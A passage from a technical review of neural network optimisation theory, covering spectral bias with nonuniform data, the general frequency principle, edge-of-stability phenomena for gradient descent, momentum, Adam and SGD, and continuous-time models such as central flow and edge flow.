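The eigenvalue rates above assume evenly spread inputs. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, allowed the density of training points to differ from one stretch of the circle to the next. They showed that a mode with eigenvalue λ is still a wave within each stretch, but its local frequency depends on the density p there:

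k = √(p / πλ)

Within a mode, which is learned at a single rate, the local frequency is therefore twice as high where the data are four times as dense. Solving the formula for the rate gives λ = p/(πk²), so learning is slower at high frequencies and faster where data are dense. In modes computed for three densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the local frequencies closely matched the formula for both a two-layer network and a ten-layer one.

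The network still learns low frequencies first within a region of constant data density, but not always across regions of different density. In one experiment, half of the circle had dense data and the other half sparse data, and the target combined a slow wave with a fast one. The network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the slow wave in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense half. If the fast wave had been noise, stopping training early would not have prevented the network from fitting it.

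*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) notes that most real data sets are highly clustered and proves that frequency bias still occurs with nonuniform data.

The shape of the data matters as well. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with position z between 0 and 1 along the curve and a distance from the centre of

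R(z) = 1 + ½ sin(2πLz)

where L is the number of petals and L = 0 gives a circle. The target was a sum of ten waves along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. The more petals the curve had, the weaker the spectral bias and the lower the training error. In a second experiment, networks had to classify points according to whether a single wave was above or below a threshold, and their accuracy also rose with the number of petals.

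The network's inputs are positions in the plane, not positions along the curve. At the steepest parts of a 20-petal flower, a small change in z, the position along the curve, moves the point about ten times as far as on the circle. The network can therefore produce a high-frequency wave along the curve from a lower frequency in the plane, which it learns sooner. Two networks trained on the same flower from different initial weights agreed at nearly all the training points but differed widely elsewhere in the plane, so the data determined the function only along the curve.

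### The general frequency principle

The general frequency principle, which Wang and Gu published in October 2026, applies to weighted sums of n fixed functions on a bounded box:

h(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x)

Full-batch gradient descent trains only the coefficients c, starting from zero, on the squared error over the whole box. A network with a fixed NTK behaves much like this model, where the fixed functions are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights.

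Their first result bounds how much of each frequency the model can ever learn. It assumes that the Fourier amplitudes of the functions φ fall at least as fast as 1/k^(ν+1), that those of the target fall more slowly, as 1/k^α with α < ν + 1, and that the learning rate is below the stability threshold. Under these assumptions, the ratio of the model's amplitude to the target's is at most a constant times k^(α−ν−1) at every step of training. The ratio therefore tends to zero at high frequencies however long training lasts, because the model is limited in what it can represent.

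A second set of theorems deals with speed, measured by the distance to the best fit the model can achieve. If the target is a single wave, the fraction of the error that remains after t steps is

ρ(t) = Σⱼ ϖⱼ (1 − ηλⱼ)ᵗ

Here λⱼ are the eigenvalues that govern training, and ϖⱼ is the share of the wave's representable part that lies along mode j. The model learns a frequency slowly if most of this part lies along modes with small eigenvalues. From the formula, Wang and Gu derive upper and lower bounds on the learning time for learning rates up to 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. If the upper bound for one frequency is below the lower bound for another, the model learns the first frequency sooner.

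This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it leaves many cases undecided. The researchers tested 32 frequencies, which form 496 pairs of a lower and a higher one. The bounds determined the order for 206 pairs when the fixed functions were 64 Legendre polynomials, and for 317 pairs when they were sine and cosine waves whose amplitude decreased with frequency. The lower frequency came first in every pair whose order was determined.

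When a target contains two waves, the error in one can leak into the other, because the waves are generally not modes of the model. The theorem for this case needs additional conditions that limit the leakage, and Wang and Gu note that a large difference in amplitude can change the order in which the waves are fitted. In one test, they trained a Legendre model on two waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies in the ratio 1 to 19. The slower wave's error fell permanently below 10 per cent after 6 steps, and the faster wave's after 111.

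The order in which a model learns frequencies also depends on how its fixed functions are scaled. If they are orthogonal waves of equal size, the model learns every frequency at the same rate and has no spectral bias. Dividing each wave by 1 + k, where k is its frequency, doesn't change which functions the model can represent, but it makes the learning speed at frequency k proportional to 1/(1 + k)². Frequency 25 then takes about 19 times as long to learn as frequency 5.

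### Why Jacobi iteration works in the opposite order

Jacobi iteration also multiplies the error in each mode by a fixed factor at every step, but it removed high-frequency errors first when applied to Poisson's equation because a different matrix sets the factors. Its matrix comes from the differential equation, and taking derivatives amplifies high frequencies. The factors for a network depend on the NTK, whose eigenvalues usually fall with frequency.

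Ainslie and colleagues make this comparison for the weighted version of the method, which moves each grid value two-thirds of the way to its Jacobi update. On a grid with N interior points, each iteration multiplies the error at wavenumber k by

1 − (4/3) sin²(πk / 2(N + 1))

For the upper half of the wavenumbers, this factor is at most one-third in size, so three iterations reduce those errors more than tenfold. For the lowest wavenumber on a grid of 128 points, the factor is about 0.9998, and a tenfold reduction takes more than 11,000 iterations. Classical multigrid methods avoid this delay by transferring the smooth error to coarser grids, where it oscillates faster relative to the grid spacing. Networks are instead slow to reduce high-frequency errors, so methods designed for one kind of solver do not carry over directly to the other.

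### Networks whose kernel changes

Each mode decays exponentially only if the kernel barely changes during training, and the theorems that guarantee this require extremely wide networks. The result that Basri and colleagues built on in 2019 requires a number of hidden units that grows as the seventh power of the number of training examples. For the 1,001 examples in their experiments, the seventh power alone is about 10²¹, but their two-layer network had 4,000 units. The measured learning times still grew at nearly the predicted rate, so the requirement seems much stricter than necessary, at least for simple targets on a circle.

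Even if the kernel changes, the equation du/dt = −Ku remains exact for very small steps of plain gradient descent, so at any moment training removes error fastest along the current kernel's modes with the largest eigenvalues. But those modes and their rates can change, so the kernel at initialisation no longer determines the whole course of training. In the tanh formula, the high-frequency part of the gradient becomes relatively stronger if the input weights grow, which is one way a changing kernel could weaken spectral bias.

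Ainslie and colleagues computed the kernel for their neural operators over the last 100 training steps, including Adam's rescaling, instead of assuming that it was constant. They trained five models on two kinds of input, and the loss levelled off in eight of the ten cases. In all eight, most of the remaining error lay along modes with small or zero eigenvalues, as the kernel account predicts.

The link between slow modes and high frequencies was less reliable. In the Fourier operators, the slow modes tended to have high wavenumbers, especially with smooth inputs. In the dense networks, each mode was spread over many wavenumbers and looked like a random direction, so no wavenumber had its own learning rate. This conflicts little with the argument about neighbouring errors adding up or cancelling, because that argument applies to inputs that are close together, whereas an operator's wavenumbers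 describe variation across its 128 outputs. A dense network treats these outputs as an unordered list, so nothing built into it favours smooth patterns among them.

For ordinary regression with a changing kernel, theory offers only partial guarantees. Wang and Gu cite work by Bowman and Montúfar that bounds how far a network can depart from the fixed-kernel predictions, given enough width and data. They leave models whose building blocks change during training to future research. The Fourier-transform bound applies to such networks, but it limits high-frequency amplitudes and does not give a learning time. The evidence that narrow, strongly changing networks also learn low frequencies first is therefore mainly experimental.

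## Evidence that sharpness rises to the stability threshold

The fixed-kernel theorems apply to networks so wide that sharpness barely changes during training. In networks of ordinary width, sharpness can grow several hundredfold if nothing stops it. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that sharpness usually stops rising at the stability threshold under full-batch gradient descent.

### A small image classifier

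Cohen and colleagues' main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In one run they used squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the stability threshold at 600. Apart from a brief dip near the start, the sharpness rose throughout the run and was still below 600 when the network reached 99 per cent training accuracy. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

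At a learning rate of 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate with growing amplitude along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the direction of greatest curvature, as the quadratic calculation predicts. At a sharpness of 202, for example, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.02, so its size grows 70-fold over 215 steps. In the experiment, the oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss, which kept falling at every step until it spiked after about 215 steps.

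A feedback called self-stabilisation brought the network's loss back down, whereas on a quadratic the loss would have kept growing. The network's loss then continued to fall over the following hundreds of steps, though no longer at every step. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above the threshold.

Changing the learning rate in the middle of a run showed that the sharpness had levelled off because of the learning rate, not because the network had no sharper regions left to enter. The researchers trained at 2/200 for 6,000 iterations, by which time the sharpness had settled near 200, and then cut the rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300.

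A small enough learning rate avoids the edge of stability but makes training slow. With cross-entropy loss, the same network needed 3,700 iterations at a rate that kept it stable throughout, and 1,000 at a larger rate. The sharpness also usually drops late in training with this loss, because the Hessian contains a factor that shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The NTK lacks that factor, and its largest eigenvalue continues to rise.

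### Other networks

Cohen and colleagues reproduced the main result in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, testing each with both losses. They also found it in deep linear networks, in networks with batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) and in a Transformer, the architecture behind language models. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so in these cases training may end before sharpness reaches the threshold.

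Standard networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 data set sharpened far more. To see how high the sharpness would go if the step size imposed no limit, the researchers approximated gradient flow, the path gradient descent would follow with infinitesimally small steps. Along this path, the sharpness of a VGG network with batch normalisation rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep the sharpness below the threshold throughout training, the learning rate would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 iterations. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 iterations.

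The same calculation gives the range of learning rates that lead to the edge of stability. In the VGG network, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η. Training at any rate between 0.0009 and about 0.32 (2 divided by the initial sharpness) therefore starts out stable and becomes unstable later. This forecast does not work for the Transformer or the deep linear network, which left the gradient-flow path while still below the threshold.

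Textbook advice is to set the learning rate at each step to 1 divided by the current sharpness. Cohen and colleagues tested this rule and found that it did clearly worse than a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The fixed rate often made the loss rise, but its larger steps more than compensated.

The 2021 paper credits several groups with observing parts of this behaviour earlier. In 2018, Xing and colleagues described gradient descent bouncing between the walls of a valley while the loss fell unevenly, and Wu and colleagues reported that the sharpness at the end of full-batch training was about 2/η. In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues observed that the sharpness in minibatch training rises to a peak that is lower for large learning rates and small batches. In 2020, they conjectured that the sharpness keeps rising as long as training remains stable, but they ran no full-batch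 experiments. The same year, Kopitkov and Indelman noticed that the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, which approximates the sharpness under squared loss, levelled off at 2/η.

### Momentum and Adam

Cohen and colleagues derived a threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov momentum, a common variant of Polyak momentum. This is lower than the Polyak threshold of (2 + 2β)/η. In runs with either kind of momentum, the sharpness rose to that optimiser's threshold and levelled off there.

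Adam requires a different measure of curvature. It divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, which is a form of preconditioning. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors and H the Hessian. Stability then depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) calculated the threshold for a version of Adam with the preconditioner P frozen. Adam's momentum weights each new gradient by 1 − β₁, so frozen Adam behaves like Polyak momentum with a learning rate of (1 − β₁)η. The threshold is therefore (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η for the usual β₁ = 0.9.

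| Optimiser | Quantity that levels off | Threshold | Threshold at η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam | Preconditioned sharpness | (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) | 3,800 |

Ordinary Adam keeps changing P, so the calculation for a frozen P might not have applied to it. But in full-batch runs on CIFAR-10, the preconditioned sharpness settled around the predicted value at every learning rate and momentum setting shown. Eight related optimisers behaved the same way. At extremely small learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness sometimes settled below the threshold.

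With P frozen, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising once training reached the edge, but with ordinary Adam it kept rising. In a close examination of 200 steps at a small learning rate, the weights began to oscillate when the preconditioned sharpness crossed the threshold, and the oscillation produced large gradients. These increased the divisors in P, which brought the preconditioned sharpness back down without reducing the raw sharpness. At a larger learning rate, the oscillation pushed the weights into a flatter region instead.

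Adam can therefore enter sharply curved regions that momentum without preconditioning cannot. In two comparisons at similar training speeds, it ended at much sharper solutions.

### Small batches

Both results become less exact with minibatches. In 2022, Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with Adam at three batch sizes. The preconditioned sharpness rose almost to the full-batch threshold at the largest batch size and stayed lower at the smaller ones. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch version of plain gradient descent, the sharpness of the full-batch loss does not always settle at a fixed value, but when it does, that value is below 2/η.

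An artificial example shows how training with SGD can be unstable even when the full-batch sharpness is below the threshold. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and each step uses one of two batches, whose losses are 50x² and 50y². Each batch loss has a curvature of 100 along its own gradient. The full loss is the average of the two, 25x² + 25y², so its sharpness is only 50. At a learning rate of 0.03, full-batch gradient descent converges because each step multiplies both weights by −0.5, but SGD diverges because each step multiplies one of the weights by −2.

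Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Let g be the gradient of a batch's loss and H the Hessian of the same batch's loss. On a quadratic, one step changes that loss by

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

Averaged over batches, this change is negative only if

E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²] < 2/η

where E stands for the average. The ratio on the left is the batch sharpness. In the example it is 100, which puts the largest stable learning rate at 0.02. At that rate SGD keeps flipping the sign of each weight's error, whereas full-batch gradient descent would reach the minimum in one step.

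In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value at all the batch sizes and learning rates tested. Full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, and the gap was wider for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

SGD with a constant learning rate never stops oscillating, even on a gently curved quadratic, because the gradient differs from batch to batch. Some ratios of curvature to gradient size are therefore about 2/η whenever training oscillates, whatever the cause. To test whether batch sharpness is more informative than these ratios, Andreyev and Beneventano increased the learning rate or reduced the batch size at different points in training. Changes made after batch sharpness had reached 2/η set off a catapult, a surge in the loss that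 carries the weights to a flatter region. Earlier changes only made the existing oscillations larger. This is good evidence that batch sharpness marks a real limit on stability.

The limit applies to an average, so an unlucky run of sharply curved batches can set off a catapult even when the settings don't change. In *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) show a related pattern for linear classifiers and two-layer networks, in which SGD with large steps may alternate between oscillation at the edge and a stable regime where the expected loss decreases. They also prove that SGD returns to the stable regime within a fixed number of steps.

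### Spectral descent and other norms

Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas the newer optimiser Muon works on whole weight matrices. Muon builds on spectral descent, which changes the gradient of each weight matrix so that it stretches vectors by the same amount in every direction it acts on. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, treat this as one case of a general rule. The new weights are the y that minimises

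∇L(w)·(y − w) + ‖y − w‖² / 2η

If ‖·‖ is ordinary length, this gives gradient descent. If ‖·‖ is the largest change in any single weight, every weight moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If ‖·‖ is the spectral norm of each layer's matrix, this gives spectral descent. The matching measure of curvature is the generalised sharpness, the largest value of dᵀHd over directions d with ‖d‖ = 1.

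Generalised sharpness can be much larger than ordinary sharpness. For example, if a loss has 1,000 weights, each with a curvature of 1 and no interaction between them, its ordinary sharpness is 1. If the norm of a step is the largest change to any single weight, a step of size 1 can move all 1,000 weights by 1 at once, so the generalised sharpness is 1,000.

In full-batch runs with several of these methods, on image classifiers and a small Transformer, the generalised sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed near or slightly above it. The ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η in the runs using spectral descent and equal-sized moves. Most of the generalised values are estimates, because finding the exact maximum is intractable for some norms, and a search with too few random starts can miss it.

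Islamov and colleagues also replaced a network's loss with its local quadratic approximation partway through spectral descent. The approximation tracked the true loss closely before the network reached the edge, but soon diverged once it was there, as it does for ordinary gradient descent. Their theory does not fully explain this, since it proves divergence above 2/η only for starting points on one line. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) gives one reason a general result is difficult. With some norms, different directions have different thresholds, so at the same learning rate some starting points converge and others diverge. For spectral descent, the two kinds of threshold compared in the paper coincide at 2/λ, where λ is the curvature in the given direction.

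The threshold for Muon itself is still unknown. Islamov and colleagues left out momentum, which Muon uses. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon trained stably on CIFAR-10 above the threshold that limits Adam and similar methods.

### Critical sharpness

The sharpness of a large language model is hard to measure because standard methods may need hundreds of Hessian-vector products, and some of the fast software used to train these models cannot compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid the Hessian. They search along the update direction that the optimiser has already computed for the smallest learning rate, η_c, at which a step would increase the loss. They define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

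The search starts with a guess, normally the result of the previous measurement. It doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss changes from falling to rising, or the reverse, and then repeatedly bisects the interval to within about one-sixteenth. Each trial requires only a forward pass, which computes the loss but no gradients. Five or six passes are usually enough.

For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted toward the directions that contribute most to the gradient. It therefore cannot exceed the sharpness, and equals it only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector. In a full-batch CIFAR-10 run, the sharpness rose steadily, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η. A critical sharpness of 2/η is weaker evidence of the edge of stability than a sharpness of 2/η, because critical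 sharpness equals 2/η whenever the step taken is just large enough to stop lowering the loss.

Kalra and colleagues therefore compared the two measures on language models of about 100 million parameters (weights). They trained these with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This weight decay, of strength γ, changes the threshold to

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

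With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the change lowers the threshold by only 0.005 per cent. The preconditioned sharpness rose to the threshold and stayed near it while the learning rate was constant. Critical sharpness followed the same trend at a lower level.

They then measured critical sharpness in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training, which used 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and through a later stage on 50 billion more. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale.

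The measurements do not show whether the model was at the edge of stability. They used batches about 60 times smaller than those in the original training, which changes the threshold. The original optimiser states were also unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps with the weights held fixed.

### Whether language models train at the edge

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for the threshold directly in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, using models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss of every batch with its quadratic approximation and froze Adam's divisors. They then simulated 25 or 50 steps of training at a range of learning rates, using the same sequence of batches each time. They counted a checkpoint as being at the edge if the lowest learning rate at which the simulated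 weights diverged was within 10 per cent of the one used in training. This test accounts for differences between batches, which a single eigenvalue of the average Hessian does not capture.

Negative curvature complicates the test because it makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate. At many checkpoints the Hessian, rescaled by Adam's divisors, had negative eigenvalues, but the most negative was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Cai and colleagues call this condition the edge of convexity. They cancelled the negative curvature with a small penalty on movement away from the checkpoint. In an example without the penalty, the simulation showed no sharp change from stable to unstable learning rates.

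Across more than 100 training runs and 3,000 checkpoints, the edge of stability was common but not universal, and it depended strongly on the learning rate. Each of the three larger models was trained at eight peak learning rates, and ten checkpoints per run were tested from the constant-rate phase. At the three lowest peak rates, 17 to 19 of the 30 checkpoints for each model were at the edge. At the three highest, only 12 of the 90 checkpoints across the three models were at the edge, and most of the others were beyond it, with a learning rate well above the estimated threshold.

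The best peak learning rate for the largest model was 0.0025, which was also the lowest rate in the sweep at which the model mostly trained beyond the threshold. At this rate and the four higher ones, the learning rate exceeded the threshold by a clear margin at 44 of 50 checkpoints. A language model can therefore train well while past the edge, as this test defines it, although the highest rates led to a higher final loss.

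With small batches, training moved to the stable side of the edge. The 43-million-parameter model stayed close to the edge for most of training with 512 or 1,024 sequences per batch. With 256, it was there only at the first few checkpoints, and after step 3,600 even the highest simulated learning rate remained stable. Across five text collections, the edge appeared at a larger batch size when training could use larger batches without a noticeable increase in the final loss. The correlation was 0.95, but it is based on only five data points.

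This seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that batch sharpness reaches 2/η at any batch size. But the two groups used different tests, and Andreyev and Beneventano mostly trained image classifiers with plain SGD. Cai and colleagues also found that image classifiers trained with SGD were at the edge of stability for much of training, but they used a batch size of 1,024. Neither set of experiments shows how batch sharpness behaves in a language model trained with AdamW on small batches.

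Both Kalra and colleagues and Cai and colleagues found that language models of around 100 million parameters often reach the threshold while the learning rate is constant. Their results are harder to compare once the rate falls. Kalra and colleagues saw the preconditioned sharpness rise again during decay, much as it did when the learning rate was cut in the 2021 experiment. Cai and colleagues found that the rise was often too small to bring training back to the edge of stability. After they cut a peak rate of 0.002 to 60, 45 or 30 per cent of its value, no later checkpoint was at the edge, whereas 26 of 36 later checkpoints were after a cut to 70 per cent from a peak of 0.008.

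Sharpness can thus keep rising while the gap between it and the threshold widens. This may have happened in OLMo-2, whose learning rate fell to less than a fifth of its peak during pre-training and then to zero in the later stage. Its critical sharpness would rise in much the same way whether the model stayed at the edge of stability or had left it.

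## Why gradient descent oscillates without diverging

In self-stabilisation, a growing oscillation pushes the weights towards flatter regions, which stops the growth. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) derived this feedback in *Self-Stabilization* by adding the cubic term to the quadratic approximation of the loss.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

A loss with only two weights, x and s, shows the effect:

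L(x, s) = ½sx²

For a fixed s, the loss ½sx² is a parabola in x with curvature s, so s is the sharpness of the valley. The derivative with respect to s is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the minimum. Gradient descent therefore lowers s whenever x is not zero, and doubling the width of the oscillation makes s fall four times as fast.

In a network, no single weight sets the sharpness S, but S still depends on the weights and has a gradient, ∇S. Let w be a point on the valley floor, u the top eigenvector of the Hessian there, and x the displacement along u. The loss gradient at the displaced point is approximately

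∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + Sxu + ½x²∇S

The first term moves the weights along the valley, and the second makes them bounce across it. A quadratic approximation of the loss contains only these two terms. The third term also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness at every step of gradient descent.

Now let y = S − 2/η, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the threshold. Two more quantities describe the surroundings:

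- α = −∇L · ∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent on the loss raises the sharpness. It is positive during progressive sharpening.
- β = ‖∇S‖² is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. It measures how strongly the oscillation lowers the sharpness.

One step changes x by −ηSx. Since S = 2/η + y, the new displacement is x − (2 + ηy)x, which gives

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

The sharpness changes for two reasons. Moving by −η∇L raises it by ηα, and moving by −½ηx²∇S lowers it by ½ηβx². Together,

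y ← y + η(α − βx²/2)

This derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u, and that ∇L and ∇S point in directions of zero curvature. Damian and colleagues prove their main theorem without these assumptions.

### One cycle

With α = 8 and β = 4, the second rule becomes y ← y + η(8 − 2x²), so the sharpness begins to fall once |x| exceeds 2. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200, and |x| is 0.1 when the sharpness crosses it. If the many small steps are treated as continuous change, the quantity

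x²/4 − ln(x²/4) + y²/8

stays constant, and this determines the turning points of the cycle.

| Moment | Approximate step | Sharpness | Size of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness crosses the threshold | 0 | 200 | 0.1 |
| Sharpness is highest | 90 | 206 | 2 |
| Oscillation is widest | 110 | 200 | 5.7 |
| Sharpness is lowest | 135 | 194 | 2 |
| Cycle starts again | 220 | 200 | 0.1 |

Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages. In the first, progressive sharpening, x is tiny and the sharpness rises by about ηα, here 0.08, per step. The second, blow-up, begins when the sharpness reaches the threshold of 200, and x grows exponentially while the sharpness keeps rising. The third, self-stabilisation, begins when |x| passes 2. The sharpness then falls, but x keeps growing until the sharpness is back at 200. In the fourth, the return to stability, the sharpness is below the threshold and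 x shrinks. When |x| drops below 2, the sharpness starts to rise again.

The oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss, so at its widest it adds more than 3,000 times as much as at the start of the cycle. This explains why a network's weights can oscillate for a couple of hundred steps before the loss visibly spikes.

With a suitable change of variables, the two rules become the Lotka–Volterra equations, a classical model of predators and prey. The oscillation corresponds to the predators, whose numbers keep growing for a while after the prey begin to decline. A larger α makes the swings in sharpness bigger, while a larger β makes the oscillation narrower.

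### Descent under a limit on sharpness

Over a full cycle, x and y return to their starting values, so the weights make no lasting progress along u or ∇S. In all other directions they take ordinary gradient steps. The long-run path resembles projected gradient descent on L(w) under the constraint S(w) ≤ 2/η. Projected gradient descent takes a gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint.

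This explains the loss curve at the edge of stability. The loss falls at every step of the constrained path, and the oscillation adds temporary spikes. Training can still be fast because the constraint blocks only two of the many directions in which the weights can move.

The theorem of Damian and colleagues guarantees that gradient descent stays close to the constrained path for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). The length of a cycle scales the same way, so the guarantee covers a limited number of cycles rather than a whole run. The theorem also assumes that α stays positive, that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved.

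In experiments, the predictions closely matched the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer Transformer, and gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training. Some runs, especially with logistic loss, violated the condition on the fourth derivative, and predicting them required a generalised version of the equations. Training also looked much more chaotic once several eigenvalues became unstable, a case the theorem does not cover.

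### The central flow

Usually, several eigenvalues are unstable at once. With k of them, an exact description has to track on the order of k² interacting quantities. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* avoids this by describing only the time-averaged path of the weights, called the central flow.

With one unstable eigenvalue, averaging the gradient at w + xu removes the middle term, because x is positive as often as it is negative. The x² term remains. If σ² is the average of x², the averaged weights follow

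dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

The second term is a penalty on sharpness, and the constraint fixes its strength. Along this path the sharpness changes at the rate η(α − ½βσ²). In experiments it stays near 2/η, so the rate must be zero on average, and therefore

σ² = 2α/β

In the worked example, σ² is 4, so the typical displacement is 2. Substituting this value turns the bracket into ∇L + (α/β)∇S. Since α = −∇L · ∇S, the added term exactly cancels the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness. The central flow therefore follows nearly the same constrained path that Damian and colleagues derived, though its derivation is shorter and informal. If α becomes negative, the penalty disappears and the flow leaves the edge of stability.

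When several eigenvalues are unstable, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². It describes how widely the weights oscillate in each direction and how the oscillations are correlated. Three requirements determine Σ: no eigenvalue may rise above 2/η, the weights may oscillate only along directions whose curvature equals 2/η, and no variance may be negative. Finding Σ requires solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

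Cohen and colleagues tested the result on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from Transformer layers, at a learning rate of 0.01. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and its second largest at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but kept moving farther from ordinary gradient flow. Later, with three eigenvalues at the threshold, the oscillations looked erratic, but the central flow still predicted their average size in each direction.

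The flow predicts the smoothed training loss as

average loss ≈ L(w) + (sum of the variances in Σ)/η

where w is the averaged position. This closely matched the smoothed loss curves of real runs on several architectures and at several learning rates. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the first part, the loss along the central flow, never rises. The recorded loss is higher because the actual weights are on the walls of the valley while their average runs near its floor.

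According to this account, doubling the learning rate η doubles the speed of the flow, but it also halves the sharpness limit, which can change where the flow goes. Because of the penalty, the loss at any given point usually falls more slowly along the central flow than along gradient flow with the same η, and never faster.

The predictions become less accurate at large learning rates. Large spikes can make them wrong, and on some problems small errors in Σ accumulate over a long run. Both problems are more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. Cohen and colleagues also derived central flows for adaptive optimisers.

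### Curvature along a long path

The analyses so far begin once training is near the edge. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why gradient descent should get there at all. His starting point is a function of two consecutive positions, w and w′, which he calls the edge coupling:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Setting the function's gradient with respect to w to zero gives the gradient descent step from w to w′. If the gradient with respect to w′ is also zero, the next step returns to w. The two points are then either the same fixed point or two different points between which gradient descent alternates.

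The link to curvature comes from the change in loss over one step d. If r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, then

L(w + d) − L(w) = −½‖d‖²(2/η − r)

A step with r below the threshold lowers the loss, and a step with r above it raises the loss. Adding up all the steps gives a lower bound on the highest curvature along the path:

highest r ≥ 2/η − 2(greatest possible fall in loss)/(sum of squared step lengths)

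For example, suppose the learning rate η is 0.01 and the loss can fall by at most 2. Once the squared step lengths add up to 0.04, the curvature along at least one step must have been 100 or more. When they add up to 0.4, this bound rises to 190. If the sum grows without limit and the loss stays bounded, the average curvature, weighted by squared step length, converges to 2/η, which is 200 here.

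This result is exact for any loss with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks unless the kink is smoothed. It shows that gradient descent cannot keep taking substantial steps without meeting curvature near 2/η, but not that it will keep taking such steps on a given network. On a quadratic with a stable learning rate, for example, the steps shrink quickly, so their squared lengths have a finite sum and the curvature need not approach the threshold. Litman acknowledges that the theorem also does not predict how long training stays near the threshold or how quickly the loss falls there.

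### Rod flow and edge flow

The central flow holds the sharpness exactly at the threshold, so it misses the overshoot when training first reaches the edge. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) describes this transition with three coupled equations. The centre of the oscillation follows the average of the gradients at its two ends. The direction of the oscillation turns towards the top eigenvector. The size of the oscillation, x, grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to S − 2/η, as in the rule for x above. The feedback takes time to build up, which produces the overshoot.

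On a convolutional network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, edge flow and the central flow predicted the loss about equally well, but only edge flow reproduced the early swings in sharpness. Marion then simulated a smaller network and split each step of the centre into eight smaller steps. This suppressed the loss spike at the start of the edge of stability without disturbing the self-stabilisation, which suggests that the spike comes from the length of the discrete steps and is not essential to the feedback. Marion leaves a rigorous analysis of edge flow's errors to future work.

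Rod flow treats two consecutive positions of gradient descent as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and half-length. An earlier version could not follow the transition to the edge of stability. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) traced the failure to a quantity that mixed the slow drift of the weights with their oscillation. They rebuilt rod flow from the edge coupling, a function on which the midpoint moves downhill and the half-length moves uphill.

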